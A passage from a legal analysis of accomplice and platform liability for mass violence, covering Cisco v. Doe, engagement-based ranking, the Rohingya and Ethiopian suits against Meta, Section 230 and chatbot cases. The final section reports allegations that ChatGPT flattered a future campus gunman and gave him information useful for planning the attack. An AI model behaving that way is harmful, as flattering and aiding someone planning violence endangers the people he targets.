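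On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) that courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. Victims who cannot sue a torturer under the statute therefore cannot use it to sue someone who helped him. The Court preserved claims for only three torts, all recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the ruling also bars claims over genocide.

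One plaintiff had also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Court held that this act does not cover aiding and abetting, and only Sotomayor disagreed with that result. Cisco had also asked the justices to decide whether a helper must act with purpose or only with knowledge, but the order granting review, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), left that question out. The question therefore remains unsettled in American courts, which will probably never need to answer it under this statute.

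Other routes remain, but each is narrow. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) mentions the Anti-Terrorism Act, a human-trafficking statute, state law and foreign law. The anti-terrorism claim in *Taamneh* is open only to Americans and their families, and only if a group the US government has designated as terrorist was behind the attack. Batt's *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* (2026) suggests suing in foreign courts or bringing foreign-law claims in American ones. In 2024 a Florida jury held the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives. Batt, who works for an organisation that litigates against technology companies, also warns that a foreign court may lack jurisdiction over an American company and that evidence is harder to get from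 abroad.

None of this affects criminal law. A prosecutor outside the United States could still charge an American executive with complicity if the executive came within the prosecutor's reach.

### Three ways to supply a model

The table applies these tests to three AI suppliers. It assumes that killings follow and that the model's help was substantial.

| Test | General model sold to all comers | Service continued after a specific warning | Model built for a propaganda client |
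|---|---|---|---|
| Customary law: knowledge | Not satisfied | Satisfied for later help, if the warning was clear | Satisfied if the builder knew of the planned crimes |
| ICC, Article 25(3)(c): purpose | Not satisfied | Doubtful without special treatment | Judges could infer it from the design |
| ICC, Article 25(3)(d): knowledge of a group's plan | Not satisfied | Probably satisfied if the customer is such a group | Probably satisfied on the same condition |
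| US civil law: culpable participation | Not satisfied | Doubtful | Probably satisfied if the builder knew of the planned crimes |
| German law: accepting a recognised risk | Possible if safeguards are poor | Probably satisfied | Probably satisfied |

General suppliers are the least likely to be liable almost everywhere, because they may know that some customers are dangerous without knowing what any one of them plans. German law could be stricter. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) had prosecutors and legal scholars separately analyse variations on a case in which a user makes illegal images with a generative model. They concluded that the user is the main offender but that the person responsible for the model could be an aider. Conditional intent is enough for aiding, meaning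 that the person recognises that a crime may happen and accepts it.

Under this approach, a ban in the terms of use does not protect the provider and may even show that the provider foresaw the crime. Safeguards matter more. If they are state of the art and reduce the risk to a level the criminal law tolerates, aiding and abetting is unlikely. If they are missing or outdated, a court may conclude that the provider accepted the risk. The provider of a downloadable model must have safeguards in place when the user downloads it, while the provider of a hosted model must keep them up to date because the question of complicity arises again with every request.

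The reasoning about knowledge also applies to calls for genocide, and German courts can try genocide committed abroad. But the images in the study are illegal in themselves, while a call to kill may belong in a film script or a history lesson. No filter can reliably distinguish these uses from real incitement by the words alone, so a court should expect less of a provider's filters here. Nearly every provider bans violent content, so a ban is also weak evidence about any one provider.

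A specific warning can give a supplier knowledge of a customer's crimes. Suppose a human rights group sends an AI company a customer's account name, translated messages that call for killing, and reports of murders in the villages those messages mention. If an executive reads this and leaves the account open, the company gives any later help knowingly, as Tesch did when he made his deliveries. The warning does not make the company's earlier help criminal.

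American prosecutors might still fail, because federal criminal law usually requires a helper to want the crime to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes the 2014 case in which they charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Officials had repeatedly warned FedEx about such pharmacies, and it allegedly kept some as customers after learning of arrests. But it treated them like any other customer. The judge doubted that prosecutors could prove intent and noted that two drug agents in regular contact with FedEx had never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy. The government dropped the case four days into the trial.

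Managers of the classified-advertising site Backpage had no such defence. Its staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to hide what they offered, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation, and limited the number of reports they sent to a child-protection centre. Two officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. The convictions were for facilitating prostitution rather than aiding and abetting, but the intent required was similar. Just Security draws three questions from the two cases: how detailed the help was, whether it was mainly useful to criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them.

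The answers to all three questions would count against a contractor who built a model for a propaganda client by training it on calls for extermination, teaching it the local code words for killing and testing which version made readers angriest. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, similarly argues that people who deliberately design a generative system for crime could be accomplices to what its users do with it, but treats companies that put a lawful system on the market quite differently. But even a custom-built model is not proof of complicity in genocide. A contractor who believed that the client wanted only to win an election would lack the necessary knowledge, as van Anraat did.

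### Landlords, grocers and aid agencies

A common objection to the knowledge standard is that it would make every supplier of a general tool an accomplice. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in ten million is planning an ethnic massacre. The company can be almost certain that it is serving at least one such person, and the same is true of telephone companies and map publishers. If that certainty counted as knowledge, no company could sell a widely used tool without risking liability as an accomplice.

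Courts have not treated every supplier as complicit. Tesch's crime was to keep supplying gas to a customer after learning what the customer did with it. The requirement that assistance have a substantial effect on the crime excludes many other suppliers. Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute does not state how large a contribution must be. In 2011, ICC judges read in a requirement that it be significant, because otherwise the article could cover any landlord or grocer who dealt with a criminal group.

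German courts have a rule for everyday business dealings, which they applied in 2000 to bank employees who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously. An employee who knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime is an accomplice. An employee who only thinks this possible is usually not, unless the risk is so obvious that he has in effect taken the customer's side. This rule would protect most suppliers of general-purpose AI, even under a standard as low as conditional intent.

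Humanitarian aid is a harder case for the knowledge standard. After the Rwandan genocide, Hutu militias controlled refugee camps in Zaire, and relief agencies knew that the militias were stealing food meant for refugees and using the camps to regroup. Some agencies left, while others stayed because leaving would have let refugees starve. Their aid could arguably meet both the knowledge and substantial-effect requirements, yet almost nobody would call the agencies accomplices. A court therefore needs a way to consider why a supplier kept helping and whether it could have withheld only the dangerous part of its help. An AI company usually can, because it can close one account without cutting off a whole region.

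Any test based on knowledge also gives companies an incentive not to find out. American courts partly address this by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, but a company that has never collected the information may not be avoiding it on purpose. False warnings are another problem, since a government could try to silence a newspaper by reporting its account as a source of incitement. A company that receives a warning should have time to check it, and should be found to have guilty knowledge only if it decides to continue after the facts are clear.

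### The three scenarios

In scenario A, the chatbot company is a general supplier that knows nothing about the militia leader, so its managers are not accomplices under any of the international tests. A German court would also ask how good its safeguards were. If someone had sent the managers the leader's account name and messages, and they had kept serving him, they could have aided both his instigation and the killings. In scenario B, the original developer does not know about the station, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would place liability mainly on whoever last modified the model. The station's managers face a much greater risk of liability. If they knew that listeners were killing members of the minority and kept running a service that suggested where to find the victims, they could be guilty of aiding those killings. They could also be guilty of aiding genocide if they knew that the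 killers wanted to destroy the group. Neither charge would require anyone at the station to have genocidal intent. The ICC's purpose test might still protect managers who cared only about the size of their audience. In scenario C, the platform resembles the companies in *Taamneh*, unless a court regards its ranking system as a different kind of help. Shah concluded in *The Consequences of Inaction* that social media executives were not criminally liable for anti-Armenian posts during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, because they had not personally endorsed and amplified the posts. Requiring endorsement seems too strict, since Tesch could be convicted without having endorsed the murders. An executive who knew that particular posts were directing attackers to their victims and refused to remove them would have a weaker defence.

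## Amplification: when a platform answers for what its ranking system spreads

In *Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court treated recommendation algorithms as part of the ordinary service platforms gave to almost anyone. People who sue platforms over mass violence argue that pushing a call to kill into a stranger's feed is the company's own act, separate from storing what someone else wrote. American courts disagree about this, and the answer depends partly on what a ranking system does to a post.

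### From candidate post to feed

When a user opens the app, software first collects candidate posts. They come from accounts and groups the user follows and, on most large platforms, from strangers whose posts have interested similar people. Filters take out posts that the platform has already marked as breaking its rules. A model then estimates how likely this user is to like, share or comment on each remaining post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

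score = *a* × P(like) + *b* × P(share) + *c* × P(comment)

Finally, it sorts the posts by score, makes small adjustments such as spacing out posts from the same account, and fills the feed. The model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that included a points system from 2018. According to the Wall Street Journal, a like was worth 1 point, a plain share 5 and a substantial comment 30. The example below uses those weights with invented probabilities.

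| Post | P(like) | P(share) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wedding photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
| A post calling a minority "snakes" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 + 0.20 + 1.50 = 1.74 |

The photograph is five times as likely to get a like, but the hostile post scores about three times as high, mostly because of the comments. With equal weights, the photograph would score higher, 0.22 to 0.13. A comment that says "this is a lie" counts as much as one that agrees. As the post reaches more feeds, it collects more comments, which raise the model's estimates for the next users. Its author also has a reason to write another hostile post.

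Ranking software can promote hostile posts without anyone designing it to, but the company can change how it ranks them. Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in 2020. The Washington Post reported from the leaked documents that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before.

### How much ranking favours hostile posts

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking system showed about 800 American users in February 2023 with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the system chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38 per cent. Ranking therefore made the feed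 more hostile, but much of the hostility also appeared in the chronological feed.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, a 2025 paper, reports controlled experiments that varied the ranking rule. When the rule both rewarded engagement and personalised the results, audiences became more polarised and consumed more ideologically extreme material.

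Reordering a social media feed can also change how people feel about the other political party. In an experiment that Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when people saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more.

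*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) lasted much longer. It randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or one of five alternative ranking systems, which altered their feeds on three platforms for six months during the same election. The alternatives reduced polarisation without lowering engagement, but had no effect on support for partisan violence.

A chronological feed is not a simple solution either. Researchers working with Meta, Facebook's owner, gave thousands of users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil language but more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

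This evidence suggests that ranking by engagement moderately favours hostile posts, but it is weak evidence about massacres because the participants were Americans in peacetime and the posts were mostly partisan insults. Even the German study of Facebook and attacks on refugees did not isolate the effect of the ranking system.

### What Meta knew in Myanmar

Facebook had warnings about Myanmar well before the army's 2017 operations. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on the platform and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. Yet Reuters later found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

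The UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and called the company's response slow and ineffective. One post accused a human rights defender of being a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission, and commenters called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break the rules. The post came down several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company.

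In August 2018, a year after most of the Rohingya had fled, Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing, then commander of Myanmar's army, along with other military figures and organisations. It admitted that it had been too slow to act. That November it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed with BSR's conclusion that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. By then it had 99 Burmese-language reviewers, and it said it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of the year.

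These findings are good evidence that the company ignored specific warnings. They provide much less evidence about ranking, because they mostly concern posts that Facebook failed to remove. Someone who blames the ranking system still has to show how many people saw a post because of it, and only the company's own records could show that number.

### The Rohingya suits

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for at least $150 billion, and lawyers in London gave notice of a parallel claim. The American complaint alleged that Facebook was a defective product because its 2009 ranking system promoted hateful posts and the resulting likes and comments encouraged users to write more of them. A trial judge dismissed the American case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline.

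On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that Section 230 barred the claims. Under the three-part test it applied, a defendant is immune if it provides an interactive online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from somebody else.

Nobody disputed the first part. To explain the plaintiffs' theory, the court imagined a user who posts a recipe for Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story draws angry comments, so Facebook boosts it, and the user posts more conspiracies instead of recipes. But on the second part, the judges held that matching users with posts is what a publisher does, even when users did not ask for those posts. On the third, they found that Facebook had not contributed to what made the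 posts unlawful. The complaint did not plausibly allege that the system treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts.

The plaintiffs had also asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230. Their own expert could not find any Myanmar case about a social media company, and the judges refused the request.

All three judges still thought that their court's earlier decisions had stretched the immunity too far, and two of them urged the full court to reconsider. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing, which Meta opposed, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. In November another panel was still citing the April decision. Even a win on immunity might not be enough for the plaintiffs, because the appeals court never said that the trial judge was wrong about the deadline, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's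 *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) points out.

The plaintiffs might have done better with an argument about reporting tools. Users in Myanmar could post in Burmese but allegedly had to report posts through an English interface. The plaintiffs barely mentioned this on appeal, so the court treated the argument as forfeited. The Ninth Circuit has since allowed a claim over inadequate reporting tools to proceed in a sex-trafficking case, *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), because a company can improve such tools without monitoring posts. The ruling is not binding itself but follows a binding precedent.

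### A professor in Bahir Dar

Meareg Amare taught chemistry at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia's Amhara region. In October 2021, during the government's war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the TPLF. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that they also gave his department and home address. Some commenters complained that the posts only warned him and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

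His son, Abrham Meareg, petitioned Kenya's High Court in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group. Other posts had falsely accused Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser, of working for the Front. The petitioners allege that Facebook's ranking system promoted hateful and dangerous posts during the war. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

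Meta argued that it is not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms send disputes to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, because a contractor in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook content when the petitioners sued. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) reports that the court found the legal questions new and complex enough for a bench of several judges. Meta asked for permission to appeal. The next hearing, listed for 12 November 2026, concerned new evidence the petitioners wanted to add, so the court had not yet considered whether Meta was liable.

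This case has two advantages over the Rohingya suit. Section 230 does not bind a Kenyan court, and the petitioners rely on constitutional rights rather than on a claim that Facebook is a defective product. The evidence is also more like RTLM's broadcast of a licence number, since it concerns a named man, an address and a killing within weeks. But Meareg's colleagues and neighbours may already have known where he lived. The petitioners also have to separate the company's two alleged failures, leaving the posts up and ranking them highly.

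Gathimba reports that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removal might have hurt the engagement figures the company introduced in 2018. If the court accepts this account, it would be much stronger evidence of fault than the ranking formula alone, because it would mean that people at the company knew of the danger and chose engagement anyway.

### Whose act is a recommendation?

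Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when most services did little ranking. The main American rulings on ranking and recommendation are below.

| Case | What happened | Does Section 230 cover the recommendation? | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook* (Second Circuit, 2019) | Hamas attacks in Israel | Yes, by two votes to one | Over; the Supreme Court declined to hear it |
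| *Anderson v. TikTok* (Third Circuit, 2024) | A ten-year-old's death after a "Blackout Challenge" video | No | TikTok dropped its Supreme Court appeal |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | The 2015 murders at a Black church in Charleston | Yes, by two votes to one | Over; the Supreme Court declined to hear it |
| *Doe 1 v. Meta* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Attacks on the Rohingya | Yes, under existing precedent | Plaintiffs asked for a rehearing |
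| *Patterson v. Meta* (New York Court of Appeals, 2026) | The 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo | Not decided for Meta, Google and Reddit | Dismissed |

The plaintiffs in *Force* said that Facebook's algorithms had introduced thousands of terrorists to one another, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting*. The majority held that arranging other people's content is part of publishing it. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this point because he thought that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it adds its own message that the user will like the suggestion.

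In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit reached a similar result with different reasoning. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a platform's choices about what its feeds display as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment can protect. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, it cannot also be information that somebody else provided.

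That reasoning has a gap, because the *Moody* majority was discussing platforms that apply their own content rules and said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to how users behave. A system that promotes whatever draws comments is close to the kind the Court left out. A more basic objection is that an editor who puts a reader's letter on the front page has made an expressive choice but has still published someone else's letter. The law professor Eric Goldman makes much the same point, arguing that every decision to publish raises one item above others.

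Goldman's view seems to fit what Congress wrote better, since publishers have always chosen what to promote. Katzmann's is more convincing for suggestions such as "people you may know", where no user has written anything. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the Rohingya opinion, would instead distinguish simple systems from advanced personalised ones that even their designers may not understand. Judge Marsha Berzon replied that a recommendation conveys the company's message however the software produces it.

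Dylann Roof murdered Clementa Pinckney and eight other people. In *M.P.*, Pinckney's daughter alleged that Facebook had fed Roof racist material. The judges said she was challenging how Facebook "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim’s Child* (2025). They also said she would have lost even without Section 230 immunity, because her allegations did not show that Facebook had caused the shooting.

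Causation also decided the Buffalo suits. Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people in May 2022 and later told a court he had believed what he read online. To get around Section 230, the survivors and families argued that the platforms were liable "because their platforms are addictive, regardless of content", in the words of Everytown Law's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026). A trial judge let the cases proceed in 2024, but an appeals court dismissed them in 2025.

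On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The majority rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because the shooter's actions were so extraordinary that they broke the causal chain. It did not address whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The claims against Discord, Twitch and 4chan failed because the complaints did not specify what was addictive about those platforms. One of the families' lawyers said they were considering their options.

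*NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote. She thought the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products. But the alleged harm was to the shooter, who then researched and planned the murders at length, and she knew of no case in which provocative content was the proximate cause of a violent crime.

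The less the families' claim depended on racist posts, the better it avoided Section 230, but the harder it became to explain why an addicted teenager would drive to a Black neighbourhood and start shooting. A claim about explicit calls to kill would make the danger easier for a jury to see, but the company could more easily say that the danger came from someone else's words.

The Supreme Court may eventually resolve the split. It avoided the question in 2023, in a case against Google. In August 2026, Meta asked it to use a Nevada case to decide how far the immunity reaches (Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026)).

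### Europe's duty to assess risk

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the serious risks that their services create, at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover the ranking system, and the risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate and public security.

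Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the ranking system. An outside auditor checks compliance every year, and approved researchers can request data. Platforms must also offer users a feed that is not based on profiling.

In the wedding example, a platform would have to assess whether giving comments a weight of 30 helps spread calls to violence, test a lower weight and record the result. If it never assessed this risk, the European Commission could fine it without identifying a killer or showing that any post met the test for incitement.

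The Act requires "reasonable" measures, which leaves much room for argument, and a company can produce a long assessment without changing anything important. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and for failings in advertising records and researchers' access to data. Such violations are easier to prove than flaws in the design of a ranking system. In January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to the risks of its ranking systems, including a planned switch to one based on Grok.

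The Act also covers only risks in the Union, so a platform could ignore risks in Ethiopia without breaching Article 34. Fines do not go to victims. Users can claim compensation under Article 54, but they have to prove that the breach caused their loss.

The Act keeps a separate immunity for individual posts. A host is not liable for illegal content until it knows about it, and must then remove it quickly. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that YouTube did not acquire that knowledge merely by recommending videos automatically. But if a platform in Europe receives a clear warning about a particular post and does not remove it quickly, it loses the immunity, whereas an American court would probably still protect it.

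### Free expression and scale

Meta argued in the Charleston case that arranging posts is traditional editorial work, and that the rule "applies with equal force" when an algorithm does it, as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Urges SCOTUS To Reject Bid To Revive Claims Over Church Shooting*. Some free-speech groups partly agree. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) says that removing all recommendation algorithms from Section 230 would have devastating consequences for speech online. The Institute would keep immunity for amplification as such, but not for harmful design decisions that the company could separate from publishing.

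A platform facing ruinous claims might bury anything about an ethnic conflict, including reports by the victims. Even a suit that fails is expensive. Cope (2026) makes this point for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. The article discusses a ruling that platforms cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies them the immunity. The expense would hurt small services more than Meta.

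Platforms also say they handle too many posts to catch every dangerous one, and arithmetic supports this claim. Suppose users write a billion posts a day and 10,000 of them, or one in 100,000, call for killing. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag 9,500 calls to kill and about a million innocent posts. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged posts would be a real call to kill. These numbers are invented, but any filter for something very rare has this problem.

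Scale is a poor excuse for failing to act on a post that someone has already reported, and the UN mission reported the threatening post to Facebook four times. It is also a poor excuse for the choice of ranking weights, because a company can give comments less weight across the whole service, or in one country during a crisis, without judging any single post. Legitimate speakers would lose some reach, including activists whose posts start arguments. But this is a much smaller intrusion than removing a million posts by mistake, and the experiments with alternative rankings suggest that platforms can sustain the change.

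### Scenario C

The platform's best defence in the United States is Section 230, because supporters of the armed movement wrote all the posts. In the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, a claim about the ranking system would probably fail at the outset. In the Third, relatives of the dead could argue that the platform itself acted when it placed the posts in the feeds of people who did not follow the accounts that wrote them, though the platform would reply that its system responded only to users' behaviour. If that argument succeeded, the relatives would face the Buffalo court's objection about causation. They would have a better answer than the Buffalo families did, since killing is a more foreseeable result of spreading calls to kill than of addictive design, especially once attacks have begun. They would still have to link particular killers to posts the ranking system had shown them,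 and some of the killers never saw any such posts.

Outside the United States, the victims' relatives could try suing in a court like Kenya's if the platform had enough of a presence there. Their case would be strongest with evidence that staff had read warnings and kept the ranking unchanged to protect advertising revenue. If the minority lived in the European Union, the Commission could act before anyone died. It could ask whether the company had tested what its ranking system did with calls to violence and fine it if it had not, even though no employee wanted violence. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act would not require the company to assess the danger to a minority outside the EU, even if it used the same ranking system there.

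## Authorship: whether a developer answers for what its model says

Section 230 protected Meta in the Rohingya suit because Facebook's users had written the posts. A company whose chatbot writes a call to kill cannot as easily argue that someone else wrote it. American courts have begun to deal with this problem in suits over suicides and shootings rather than massacres.

### The user, the developer or nobody

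Suppose a listener in scenario B asks the station's chatbot why food is so expensive, and it answers that the minority is hoarding grain and that he should go and deal with them. The listener only asked about prices, so it would be strange to call the answer his speech. The station's technicians and the original developer both shaped the answer through training, but nobody at either organisation chose it or knew of it, so one could conclude that it is nobody's speech.

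A company could be the author of a sentence under one legal rule and not under another, because courts look for different things. In an incitement trial, the court looks for a person who wanted the targeted group destroyed. Under Section 230, it looks for whoever helped create the text, which can include a company that did not intend any of it. In a free-speech dispute, it must also consider the people who want to read the output, whoever wrote it.

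### Text that the service itself produces

Section 230 protects a service only for information that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A service that partly creates a text is therefore also a provider of it, and Section 230 does not protect the service for that text.

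In an early analysis, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley concluded that whether a developer is liable for what its language model says depends on how the system produces its text.

| Design | What the system does | Is Section 230 likely to protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation only | Copies passages word for word from existing pages | Fairly likely, as with the snippets under a search result |
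| Retrieval | Finds relevant pages and summarises them in new words | Uncertain, because the summary may contain claims that no page made |
| Ordinary language model | Writes new text from patterns learned in training | Unlikely in many cases |

An ordinary model, however, sometimes reproduces long passages from its training data or reuses text the user pasted into the request, and then it behaves more like a service that passes on other people's words. Conversely, a quotation can lose protection if the system changes its meaning. Henderson and his co-authors mention a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things not to do.

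If they are right, a chatbot that quoted a threat from *Kangura* might be protected, while one that paraphrased it would not be, even though a listener would understand much the same thing from both. Henderson and colleagues warned courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. They opposed both a general immunity for AI companies and broad liability.

The best argument for protecting generated text is that a model learned everything from other people's writing and responds to a user's request. But RTLM's presenters also learned their vocabulary from other people, and those people did not write the broadcasts. Justice Neil Gorsuch seemed to take a similar view at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that AI can generate poetry and polemics and assumed that Section 230 would not protect such content. The legislators who wrote Section 230 have also said that it does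 not cover chatbots. A judge might give these remarks some weight, but they are not binding.

Character Technologies and Google did not raise Section 230 as a defence when they asked a Florida court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known chatbot case. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

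A German court has been clearer on the similar question of whose words a generated answer contains. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction in 2026 and treated Google as directly responsible because the overview was Google's own content. The system had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, the risk Henderson and his co-authors saw in retrieval. The ruling is provisional and concerns false statements of fact, but its reasoning would also apply to a call to kill that no source contained.

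A developer that is responsible for its model's words can still win the case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued because ChatGPT had produced a false claim that he was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds, because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it and the radio host had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

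### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, where engineers had first developed the underlying technology. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and had taken the character's replies as encouragement to die.

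On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed almost all of the plaintiff's claims to proceed. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She left the question open, although people often describe her decision as a ruling that the output was not speech. She also let the chatbot's developer rely on its users' right to receive the output, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia.

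She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She found that the companies owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were able to control.

Conway's reasoning about Google could affect developers whose models other companies use. She let Garcia argue that Google had made a component of a defective product, because it had allegedly taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order's phrase "considerable level of involvement". Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character's alleged wrongdoing. She distinguished *Taamneh*, in which Twitter had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else, because Google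 had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character's needs.

At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order did not establish that the chatbot caused the boy's death or that the app was defective. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman criticized the order. He thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and the only open question is who the speaker is. In his view, the defendants avoided that question by relying on their users' right to listen. That way they did not have to call themselves the publisher, an admission that could have hurt them in a defamation case. Goldman also argues that the distinction between the app and its ideas fails, because nobody can discuss a chatbot's defects without discussing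 what it says.

That criticism is strongest when the alleged defect is a call to kill, because only the meaning of such a message makes it dangerous. It is weaker for other features. For example, a court does not need to judge anything the chatbot wrote to decide whether a company should have stopped a banned user from opening a second account.

### The Florida State University suits

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, a student charged with the murders, pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Reese Gourley, who was injured, filed a separate suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting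 survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

Joshi's complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. She alleges that over several months ChatGPT flattered Ikner, discussed Hitler, fascism and earlier school shootings with him, and gave him information about guns. It allegedly told him how many victims a shooting usually needs to attract national attention, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and ChatGPT described the likely news coverage and political reaction.

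The complaint also alleges that the chatbot helped convince Ikner that change can require violence. But the answers the complaint quotes at length are replies to factual questions, and none urges him to attack anyone. Its main allegation is that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" between hundreds of conversations and alert a human reviewer.

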